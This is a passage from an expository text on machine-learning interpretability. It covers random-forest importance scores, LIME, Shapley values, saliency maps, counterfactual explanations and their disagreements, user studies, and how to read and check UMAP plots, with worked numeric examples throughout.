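The new cases provably follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the variables has the form of a Gaussian copula. Real data may not meet this condition. A second version of the method creates the new values with "knockoffs", artificial variables that imitate the correlations of the real ones. It gave the zoning variable a score of 54, while the first version gave 0.72. Both versions are meant to correct the same fault in the same model, so this 75-fold difference is a reason to be cautious about either score.

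Refitting avoids impossible test cases. The analyst removes a variable, or shuffles it to keep the number of variables the same, then trains a new forest and measures how much accuracy falls. Hooker and Mentch applied this method to a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high on the usual permutation score but quite low after refitting, presumably because other variables carried most of the same information.

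Refitting without each variable in turn requires a new forest for every variable, which would mean 4,682 forests for the genes in one of Breiman's data sets. Even then, two identical genes would both score zero, because each could replace the other. Removing genes in pairs would reveal this, but there are about 11 million pairs. Refitting also shows only whether a new forest could predict as well without the variable, while the original score measures whether the existing forest uses it.

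### Significance tests

A small drop in accuracy may be due to chance, so statisticians have developed tests to check whether it is. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (Hooker and Mentch, 2021), a review of twenty years of work on forests, describes one that compares a forest trained on the original data with another trained after shuffling a variable. The test randomly swaps trees between the two forests many times and checks whether the original difference in accuracy is larger than the differences after swapping.

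A variable can pass the test without being related to the outcome. Hooker and Mentch report that adding columns of pure noise can make a forest more accurate when the real signal is weak. The extra columns seem to keep the forest from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A test can then correctly show that a large group of noise columns improves predictions, even though any other random numbers would have worked as well.

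If 4,682 useless genes were each tested at the usual 5% level, about 234 would appear important by chance. *ShadowVIMP*, a 2026 method that selects variables by permutation, includes a correction for this.

### From prediction to cause

None of these remedies makes an importance score evidence of a cause. In their paper on conditional importance, Strobl and colleagues discuss hospitals where high rates of complications after surgery go with high death rates. Hospitals that treat more serious cases have more of both, and the link disappears among patients who are equally ill, so it isn't evidence that the complications kill patients. A forest without data on severity could still use the complication rate to predict deaths, and an ordinary permutation score would correctly show that it did. Conditional shuffling would help only if the data included severity.

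A high score for a variable with no effect of its own is sometimes useful. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* gives the example of genetic studies, where a marker that does not cause a disease may score high because it is correlated with the variant that does. The marker's score can help researchers find that variant. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases* likewise calls such scores "not outright wrong", but warns that people used to reading regression weights may not expect them.

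Knowledge of the subject can help researchers design an importance score that comes closer to measuring a causal effect. Hooker and Mentch describe a study of whether daily temperature affects the autumn migration of tree swallows, based on 25,727 records from birdwatchers at six wildlife refuges. The researchers expected warmth to matter because swallows eat flying insects. But temperature varies with the season, so shuffling it would have produced hot days in December. They therefore replaced each temperature with its difference from the average for that day and place, then compared forests trained with and without shuffling this difference. They found strong evidence of an effect at four refuges and much weaker evidence at the northernmost and southernmost ones, where they had expected temperature to matter less.

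## Explaining a single output

A forest's importance scores describe its accuracy over many cases, so they do little to explain to a loan applicant why the forest rejected her. Several families of methods are meant to explain single outputs, for networks as well as forests. Most produce an attribution, which divides the credit for one output among the input variables.

Two tiny models are enough to compare the methods. Each has two on/off inputs, A and B. One outputs 1 only if both are on, and the other outputs 1 if at least one is on. In the case to explain, both inputs are on, so both models output 1.

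### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates an opaque model's behaviour near one case with a linear model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) summarises the steps. LIME makes altered copies of the case by changing its inputs at random, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation.

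With two switches there are only four possible settings. Suppose the original setting counts fully, a copy with one input off counts w times as much, and the copy with both off counts w × w times as much. The best-fitting linear model then gives each input this weight:

"A and B": 1 / (1 + w)

"A or B": w / (1 + w)

If w is 1, all four settings count equally, and each input gets a weight of 0.5 in both models. If w is 0.25, each input gets 0.8 for "A and B" and 0.2 for "A or B". As w shrinks, these weights approach 1 for "A and B" and 0 for "A or B", which is how much each model's output drops when only one input is switched off. So LIME can distinguish the two models only if the neighbourhood is narrow, and readers of the explanation seldom know how wide it was.

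The random copies also affect the result. In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran LIME ten times on one randomly chosen patient from each of three medical data sets and compared the variables it listed. Between two runs on a random forest, an average of 9% to 18% of the variables listed in either run were missing from the other, compared with 39% to 58% for a small neural network. This shows that a single run can mislead, though one patient per data set is thin evidence for a general difference between forests and networks. Their version replaces the random copies with similar real patients, so it gives the same explanation every time, though not necessarily the right one.

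### Shapley values: sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the input variables as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds. It starts with every input at a baseline value and switches them to their real values one at a time, crediting each input with the change in the output at its turn. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, give the formula for input i:

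φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The factorial fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two inputs have only two orders. With a baseline of both off, the credit works out as follows.

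| Order | "A and B": A | "A and B": B | "A or B": A | "A or B": B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When A and B are both 1, the models "A and B" and "A or B" have the same Shapley values. But switching off A changes the output of "A and B" to 0 and leaves the output of "A or B" at 1, so the Shapley values alone don't show whether changing one input would change the output.

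The scores do have a clear meaning, because they always add up to the difference between this output and the baseline output, here 1 − 0. This property is called completeness. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, use the average output over the training data as the baseline, so their scores add up to the difference between the output for one case and that average.

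### The choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution rests on assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the scores. For Shapley values, the choice that matters most is often how to define an "absent" input. The two small models show how much the baseline matters.

| Baseline | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
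| Both off | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |
| A on, B off | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Average over all four settings | A: 0.375, B: 0.375 | A: 0.125, B: 0.125 |

All six results are correct Shapley values. The average baseline happens to distinguish the models, because an output of 1 is less common for "A and B", which leaves a larger difference from the average to explain. An applicant who receives only the final scores can't tell whether the bank compared her with an average applicant, a successful one or a row of zeros.

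When inputs are correlated, Shapley values also depend on how absent inputs are filled in. Suppose A and B are always equal in the data, each is on half of the time, and the model copies A. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in an absent input with values from the data, ignoring the inputs that are present. When both inputs are on, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. *Conditional* Shapley values fill in an absent input from cases that match the inputs that are present. B being on implies that A is on, so A and B get 0.25 each, although the model never uses B. Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

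Like ordinary permutation importance, the interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as A on and B off. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP can make a biased model look harmless if it discriminates between real people but behaves harmlessly on unrealistic inputs like these. According to Marzouk and colleagues, popular SHAP programs usually compute the interventional version.

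Patel measured the effect of two less visible choices, the random samples and how the data records age. He trained a forest of 200 trees on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then used LIME and SHAP to explain its outputs for 120 people. The forest had 12 inputs, which can form 4,096 sets, and the SHAP program sampled 1,500 sets per explanation. Repeating a run with new random samples changed age's share of the total credit about five times as much with LIME as with SHAP.

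Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age ranges, without retraining the forest. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. But for 94% of all the people, the class stayed the same while SHAP's score for age changed more than random sampling would normally explain. The forest received different ages, so this isn't necessarily an error in SHAP. The three highest-ranked inputs stayed the same for the typical person, so the scores were much more reliable for shortlisting inputs than for measuring how much age mattered.

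### Why trees are faster than networks

The Shapley formula runs over all sets of inputs, and each extra input doubles their number. A decision tree allows a shortcut. Take one leaf, one case and one fixed baseline. A mixture of the case and the baseline reaches that leaf only if certain inputs have their real values and certain others have their baseline values. If there are a inputs that need their real values and b that need their baseline values, the credit is:

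each of the a inputs: leaf value × (a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)!

each of the b inputs: −leaf value × a! × (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Inputs that don't affect whether the mixture reaches the leaf get 0. In the tree for "A and B", the mixture reaches the leaf with output 1 only if it has both real values, so a is 2, b is 0 and each input gets 1/2, as before.

The tree's Shapley values are the sums of these credits over its leaves. If a forest averages its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values. The published forest of 500 trees with 1,024 leaves each would therefore need 512,000 of these small calculations per baseline, instead of one for every set of inputs.

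Marzouk and colleagues prove that Shapley values can be calculated quickly and exactly for single trees and for forests that predict numbers, if the values are interventional or use a fixed baseline. Conditional Shapley values are NP-hard to calculate for the same models when the probabilities come directly from a data set. Calculating them would require finding the average output among the cases that match each possible set of known inputs.

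Forests that classify by majority vote are also hard to explain, because the majority is not a sum of the trees' votes. One tree's vote may or may not change the result, depending on all the others. Forests that average class probabilities avoid this difficulty. Forests with a small, fixed number of voting trees avoid it too, and Bassan and colleagues show that the running time for them is polynomial.

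*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that when the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. For a tree, that average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. A network has no such short list of separate cases, since whether a ReLU returns 0 can depend on all of its inputs. Marzouk and colleagues find that exact Shapley values are hard to compute for several kinds of network, even with a single fixed baseline. These are worst-case results, but programs for networks generally have to estimate Shapley values from samples, which brings back the random variation.

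### Gradients and saliency maps

In a neural network, the procedure that computes how the error changes with each weight can also compute how the output changes with each input. For a photograph, this gives one number per pixel, and a saliency map displays the numbers as an image. The method does not work for an ordinary decision tree, because the tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold.

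With ReLUs, the two small models become:

"A and B" = max(0, A + B − 1)

"A or B" = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

When both inputs are 1, the gradient for each input is 1 in "A and B" and 0 in "A or B". The gradient therefore distinguishes the models, but a reader could take the zeros to mean that A and B have nothing to do with the output of "A or B", even though switching both off would change it.

Integrated Gradients avoids these zeros. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the case and multiplies the average by the change in each input. Along the line from both inputs off to both on, the gradient of "A and B" is 1 only in the second half, and the gradient of "A or B" is 1 only in the first half. Each input therefore gets 1/2 in both models, so these scores, like the Shapley values, don't distinguish the two models.

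Saliency maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the original. The maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the ReLUs, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random.

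In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although the networks labelled new images no better than chance. The highlighted maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses neither a network nor training data.

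When the network's weights were randomized, Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, but their positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. A person who looked only at the outline would miss this change. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape can show through regardless of what the network computes.

Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The test result therefore depends on the task, and a map may stay unchanged on ordinary photographs partly because there is only one object to highlight. Researchers still use the original test,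 for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that the map is correct.

### What would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If A and B are both on, switching off either one changes the output of "A and B", but both must be switched off to change the output of "A or B". The Shapley values don't show this difference. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input.

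One case can have many counterfactuals. Take the lender's formula from earlier, 600 + 5 × years in current job − 40 × missed payments, and suppose the lender approves scores of 620 or more. An applicant with four years in her job and two missed payments scores 540. The lender would have approved her with no missed payments, or with 16 more years in the job. Both are true, but she can't undo the missed payments and may not want to wait 16 years.

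Someone therefore has to decide which changes count as small and which are realistic. For images, the smallest change may be as uninformative as the one that made a network label a panda a "gibbon". The smallest change can also be hard to compute for both forests and networks.

People often read attributions as if they were counterfactuals. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing. A model with one input illustrates the argument. Suppose the baseline is 0, the applicant's value is 1, and there are two possible models:

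f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x

Both f and g go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's value, so completeness requires the input's score to be 1 for both. But raising the input slightly from the applicant's value raises f and lowers g. An applicant who did this because the score was positive would hurt her application under g.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The proof also makes two assumptions:

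- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can reliably distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling", across all the models in the family. This is a worst-case result, so the scores might still work well for some trained networks.

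Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether the scores could predict if the output was sensitive to an input, and which direction of change in the input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

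One recommended approach is to test the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the outputs. In one example, this is used to check whether a network reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of computation for ten pixels, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

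### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. One test used a network with seven inputs that predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. In ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

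The disagreement was worse for text. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words in a news item, usually fewer than a tenth of the words had the same rank in both lists. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked large segments of a photograph similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001.

Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which of two conflicting attributions is right usually makes no sense, because the two measure different things. Suppose a model computes 2 × x1 + x2, and a case has x1 = 1 and x2 = 10. The gradient is 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, so x1 ranks first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2 for x1 and 10 for x2, so x2 ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, while the product measures how much each term contributes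 to the total.

This explains some of the disagreement, including the consistently poor match Krishna and colleagues found between these two methods. It doesn't explain why two runs of LIME differ. Users also don't seem to choose between methods by deciding what they want to measure. Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of the answers, people either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

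### Tests with people

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether explanations, even imperfect ones, help people make better decisions. In the study, 37 analysts, including professional fraud investigators, reviewed cases using a model's risk score, with either no explanation or one based on one of eight versions of Shapley values. Over 3,735 reviews, no version made the analysts' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident. Standard computer-based measures of an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs it emphasises, poorly predicted whether analysts would find it clear.

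Explanations that make analysts more confident but no more accurate are dangerous, because analysts may stop questioning a model that is wrong. But the study tested only one family of methods, presented in one way, so other explanations might still help.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations improve understanding. They invented a classifier for wavy lines, so they knew exactly which part of each line determined its class. The 200 participants saw lines with a highlighted region that overlapped this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's output for 20 new lines.

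People predicted worse when explanations were 70% or 55% accurate than when they were 100% accurate, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than guessing, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. So making an explanation a few points more accurate may not help the people who use it, and correctly highlighting the parts of an input that a model uses may not show them what pattern it detects there.

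Familiar images can make explanations seem more informative than they are. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces an attribution method based on simple shapes. In its user study, 43 people guessed the class of an image from the highlighted parts. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method, 91.7% with Grad-CAM and 81.6% with an older version of SHAP. People could therefore recognise the object in the highlighted parts, but they already knew what the objects looked like, and the network might have used something else in the same region. Baer and colleagues chose abstract lines to avoid this problem.

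### Short explanations and faithful ones

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a long text, where a shorter summary has to leave out more. He proposes treating the choice of explanation as a minimisation problem with two terms, the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the network. An attribution has one number per input, so it is easy to read but may be far from faithful. A pruned network can be much more faithful, but removing 95% of a million parameters still leaves 50,000 to read.

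Patel's experiment shows how much a short explanation can miss. LIME's linear model had 12 weights, and for the typical person it accounted for about 55% of the variation in the forest's outputs near that person's case. Using ranges of values instead of exact numbers raised this to 62%, which still left more than a third of the local variation unexplained.

A short explanation can be accurate, like the one-line rule for the forest of 101 one-question trees. When nobody has found such a rule, shortening an explanation makes it less accurate. Narrowing the scope of a short explanation can make it more faithful, but it then applies to fewer cases. For example, LIME could distinguish "and" from "or" when it used a smaller neighbourhood.

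Defenders of these methods generally make modest claims for them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats attributions as one signal to use alongside other ways of debugging a model. Lin and Fukuyama show that attributions can separate cases that belong to the same class for different reasons. They simulated 1,500 cases with ten inputs, in which a case could belong to the class for either of two reasons: the first input was positive and the second negative, or the reverse. A map of the raw data showed no groups, but when they grouped cases by their SHAP scores, the two reasons separated clearly for a single tree, a boosted ensemble and a neural network. Lin and Fukuyama could check this result because they had built both reasons into the data. Checking is harder with real patients or customers.

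Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients correctly identify whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. Users who care about a larger change have to try it on the model.

The same check is useful for a language model's written reasoning, which is another output of the network rather than a record of its calculations. If the text gives low income as the reason for rejecting an application, we can raise the income and see whether the decision changes.

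## Reading and checking a UMAP plot

Anyone who doubts a gap or a cluster on a UMAP plot has to go back to the data, whereas they can test an explanation of a prediction by changing the input and running the model again. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that used dimensionality reduction methods such as UMAP. They found that misinterpretation was common, particularly where authors described what they saw on the plot. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers and report that practitioners frequently use UMAP and t-SNE plots to study how clusters relate to one another, although the plots often misrepresent the distances between clusters.

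Cashman and colleagues also counted citations in 21,249 papers from 20 fields. UMAP was among the three most cited methods only in biology and medicine. The best-documented misreadings of UMAP plots also come from these fields.

### A map of human ancestry

In February 2024, *Nature* published a paper from All of Us, a project that aims to recruit a million people in the United States for research on genes and disease. It included a UMAP plot of participants' genomes, with each point coloured by self-reported race. The colours formed distinct clusters with gaps and curved paths between them. According to Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024), the gaps and curves are probably artefacts of the algorithm.

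Several geneticists objected to the figure within days. In Nature's *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, Ewan Birney warned that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and genetics are closely aligned. Roshni Patel added that genetic variation is a continuum, which nobody can objectively divide into separate groups. Alexander Bick, a co-author of the paper, said the figure had fallen short of its goal, but he did not plan a correction. The Topos Institute post reports that people did circulate the figure online in support of scientific racism.

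UMAP can split a continuum into separate clusters if the sample is uneven. Suppose ancestry varies smoothly along a line from 0 to 10, and nearly all volunteers come from the stretches 0 to 3 and 7 to 10. Each volunteer's nearest neighbours are at the same end of the line, so few or no links cross the middle and the map shows two clusters. The map would look much the same if nobody in the population fell in the middle, so a reader can't tell from it whether the gap is real or comes from recruitment.

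UMAP worked from the genomes alone, so the colours on the ancestry map could separate only because reported race is associated with ancestry. But the map is not evidence that the boundaries between groups are sharp. Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry* describes a later analysis of All of Us data, which found gradients that cut across racial and ethnic categories. Most of the genetic variation was within the groups rather than between them.

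### Lost neighbours, preserved cell types

A 2019 tutorial for biologists, *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, recommended UMAP for exploring single-cell data when there is no particular biological question. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared UMAP plots with the data behind them. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours by gene activity and the 30 nearest on the plot. They measured the mismatch between the lists with the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the two lists share about 14 cells, so the plot typically preserved fewer than half of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours.

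For each cell type, Chari and Pachter also ranked the other types from most to least similar, once in the data and once on the maps. The two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.4 or less. A map is therefore weak evidence that one cell type is more similar to a second type than to a third.

"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" compares UMAP and t-SNE with a map shaped like an elephant. The map was made by a neural network that arranges cells in any chosen shape while trying to preserve the distances between them. The paper scores each map on how well it preserves the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as UMAP and t-SNE, and the paper concludes that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

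Lause, Berens and Kobak reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024), but objected that both measure only distances, which UMAP does not try to preserve. They also measured whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belong to its own type, and whether those cells are also its neighbours in the data.

| | UMAP and t-SNE | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
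| Accuracy of cell types judged from map neighbours | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Share of true neighbours kept on the map | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured UMAP. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells of known type and got the same ranking. This is good evidence that UMAP's maps are less arbitrary than the elephant-shaped one.

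The two sets of results are compatible, because a UMAP plot can replace a cell's true neighbours with other cells of the same type. In a type with 1,000 cells, all ten of a cell's neighbours on the plot could be the wrong cells but still be of the right type. *Ptolemy* (2026), which maps analyses of data, advises readers to trust closeness on the map and to treat long distances only as a sign that two items are unrelated. For single cells, though, even closeness is better evidence that two cells share a type than that they are especially alike.

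Lause and colleagues replied only about the elephant, and didn't address another of Chari and Pachter's findings. Biologists who combine cells from different experiments use software to remove technical differences, then often check on a map whether the cells mix. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two such programs, MNN and Scanorama. The mixing was similar when measured in the merged data, but on the UMAP maps the cells looked well mixed after MNN and separate after Scanorama. A biologist choosing between the programs by eye would have rejected Scanorama, even though it mixed the cells about as well as MNN.

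### The case for exploring with maps

Both sides agree that nobody should use the two coordinates for calculations, but they disagree about exploration. Lause and colleagues endorse using UMAP to form hypotheses, for example that a batch of data has a quality problem, that two clusters are separate or that a small group is unusual. The analyst then tests the hypothesis on the original data by other means. On this view, a false cluster only wastes the time needed to reject it.

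Chari and Pachter call UMAP plots counter-productive even for exploration. They argue that nobody can say in advance which properties a plot has preserved, so the analyst is exploring the method and the data at the same time. People also tend to adjust the settings until the plot matches their expectations, and then treat the match as confirmation.

The defence is sound for false clusters if the analyst actually runs the test. It is weaker for groups that the map fails to show, because these never become hypotheses. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE did not faithfully show clear clusters in real data sets, even after reasonable tuning. UMAP relies on neighbours in a similar way, so an analyst shouldn't take a map without clusters as evidence that the data has none.

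### Changing the number of neighbours

The easiest check is to redraw the map with different values of n_neighbors. Chari and Pachter did this for cells from mouse embryos that had grown inside or outside the uterus. Some groups of cells seemed to exist in only one condition on the map with 5 neighbours but not on the map with 50, or vice versa. In another example, raising n_neighbors from 17 to 50 altered the arrows meant to show how cells develop, and so changed the apparent course of development.

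Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, made this check into a rule. They studied a small language model with 16 attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. Each point on their map was a token in its context, described by 16 numbers that measure roughly how far each head supports or opposes that token. They had 260,000 such points and proceeded as follows:

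- They drew the main map with 45 neighbours.
- They redrew it with values from 15 up to the equivalent of 8,000. For the top value they kept one point in eight and set n_neighbors to 1,000, which reaches about as far into the data.
- They dismissed as spurious anything that did not appear on every map.
- They also varied min_dist from 0 to 0.5, which made no substantial difference.

One pattern that held up was a "fin" of spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented computer code. Wang and colleagues had not known that the model treated these spaces differently before they saw the UMAP plot. They then looked at the 16 numbers directly and found that the averages changed with the count of preceding spaces, which is better evidence than the fin's shape. The fin was not visible in a plot of the first three PCA axes, although the first two alone covered 98% of the variance.

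Three more models, trained from other random seeds, all developed a fin too. But the fin's tokens broke away from the rest of the map partway through training in only two of the four models, the main one and one of the others. Changing n_neighbors could not have revealed this difference, because every setting uses the same trained model.

The rule can discard real groups. If a rare type has 200 cells and n_neighbors is 1,000, each cell has about 1,000 links, and at least 800 of them must go to cells of other types. The group may then merge with its surroundings and fail the test because it is small. Artefacts of the sample can also survive every setting. A gap in recruitment persists until the number of neighbours is large enough to bridge it, and the study of 31 data sets found that repeated runs can reproduce chance patterns very closely.

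### Scoring links and points

When an expected cluster is missing from a map, the fault may be in the neighbour graph or in the layout. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the two by scoring the graph before UMAP draws anything. Their scores need a label for each item, such as a known cell type:

precision = weight of links to items with the same label / weight of all links

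recall = number of linked items with the same label / number of other items with that label

If a cell has three links with weights 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and the weakest leads to a cell of a different type, its precision is 1.41 / 1.58, or 0.89. If there are 100 other cells of its type, it links to only two of them, so its recall is 2%. Raising n_neighbors adds links, which raises recall but tends to lower precision, so an analyst can look for a setting that balances the two.

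If precision is low, the links pull different types together and the layout is unlikely to separate them. If the graph scores well but the map shows no clusters, the problem is probably in the layout. Low recall is harder to interpret, because a cell with 15 links reaches at most 1.5% of a type with 1,000 members, yet chains of links may still hold the whole type together. Both scores depend on labels, so they can't be used to check an unexpected cluster, which is often what an explorer most wants to do.

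Individual points can be scored without labels. One such score is the share of a point's neighbours in the data that are still its neighbours on the map. Colouring the map by this score shows which regions to distrust. But the score doesn't measure whether the gaps between clusters are accurate, since every point can score 100% however wide the real gaps are.

Other scores compare distances. Chari and Pachter found over two million small groups of cells in which the cells were all about equally far apart. They divided the largest distance within each group by the smallest, a ratio that should be about 1. On the maps, the ratio was 4 to 200 times as high as in the data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that can display this kind of distortion on the plot itself.

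The ratio also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure differences in scale between groups. If three cells are 1 unit apart from each other and three others are 50 units apart, UMAP might draw both groups as identical equilateral triangles. Both would have a perfect ratio of 1, even though the map had lost a fiftyfold difference in distance. Chari and Pachter similarly observed that the close groups and the distant groups had the same patterns of spread on the map.

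### Testing a cluster in the original data

A stronger test uses all the original measurements instead of the map. The analyst can check whether the items in a suspected cluster are closer to one another than to other items, or run a clustering program on those measurements and see whether the same group appears.

Agreement between a UMAP plot and the clusters is often weaker evidence than it looks. In the popular packages Scanpy and Seurat, the clustering program and UMAP use the same neighbour graph, so an error in the graph can make both results wrong in the same way. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes this shared graph as the de facto standard in the field.

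A cluster can also differ significantly from the rest of the data even when the data contains only one group. If we draw 1,000 random numbers from a single bell curve and split them at their average, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test gives a t-value of about 42, where 2 usually counts as significant. A better test is whether values near the split are rarer than values on either side. In this example, they are not.

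Evidence from outside the map is better still. In one of Chari and Pachter's data sets, a DNA barcode identified which of 96 drug combinations each cell had received, independently of its gene activity. If a cluster on the map matched one treatment, the analysis of gene activity alone could not have created the match. Damrich and Hamprecht also advise users to validate by experiment anything they learn from UMAP.

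Real groups can also be hard to detect from the original distances. Suppose two cell types differ in one gene out of 2,000, by five standard deviations, and all other variation is independent noise. That gene alone would separate the types almost perfectly. But the typical distance is √4,000, or 63.2, between two cells of the same type and √4,025, or 63.4, between two cells of different types. A test based on distances would hardly detect the difference, and neither would UMAP. Lause and colleagues found that cell types were much more clearly separated on the maps than in the full gene data, and suggested that distances over thousands of genes may not be worth preserving.

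### What a cluster consists of

Once a cluster seems real, the analyst next works out what its members have in common. The simplest way is to compare each input variable's values inside the cluster with its values in the whole data set. With thousands of variables, the analyst also has to decide which ones to report.

Lai, Heiter and colleagues (2025), in *InfoClus*, automate this. Their program divides the map into candidate clusters and scores each variable by how much its distribution in a cluster tells a user who knew only the overall distribution:

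information = number of items in the cluster × KL divergence

The KL divergence is 0 if the variable has the same distribution in the cluster as in the whole data. For bell curves, with mean m and standard deviation s overall and mean c and standard deviation t in the cluster, it is

ln(s / t) + (t² + (c − m)²) / (2s²) − 1/2

Suppose two genes each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 overall. In a cluster of 100 cells, gene A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and gene B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Gene A carries 232 units of information and gene B carries 12.5.

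To keep explanations short, InfoClus divides the total information by a penalty, α + (number of statistics)^β, where the user chooses α and β. Each gene needs two statistics, its mean and its variance. With α = 1 and β = 2, gene A scores 232 / 5, or about 46, for this cluster alone. Adding gene B lowers the score to 244 / 17, or about 14, so the program would report only gene A.

Another approach is to train a surrogate classifier, such as a small decision tree, to distinguish the cluster's members from everything else. The classifier's tests, such as "gene A above 1.2", then describe the cluster. Lai and colleagues mention versions that use boosted trees or logical rules.

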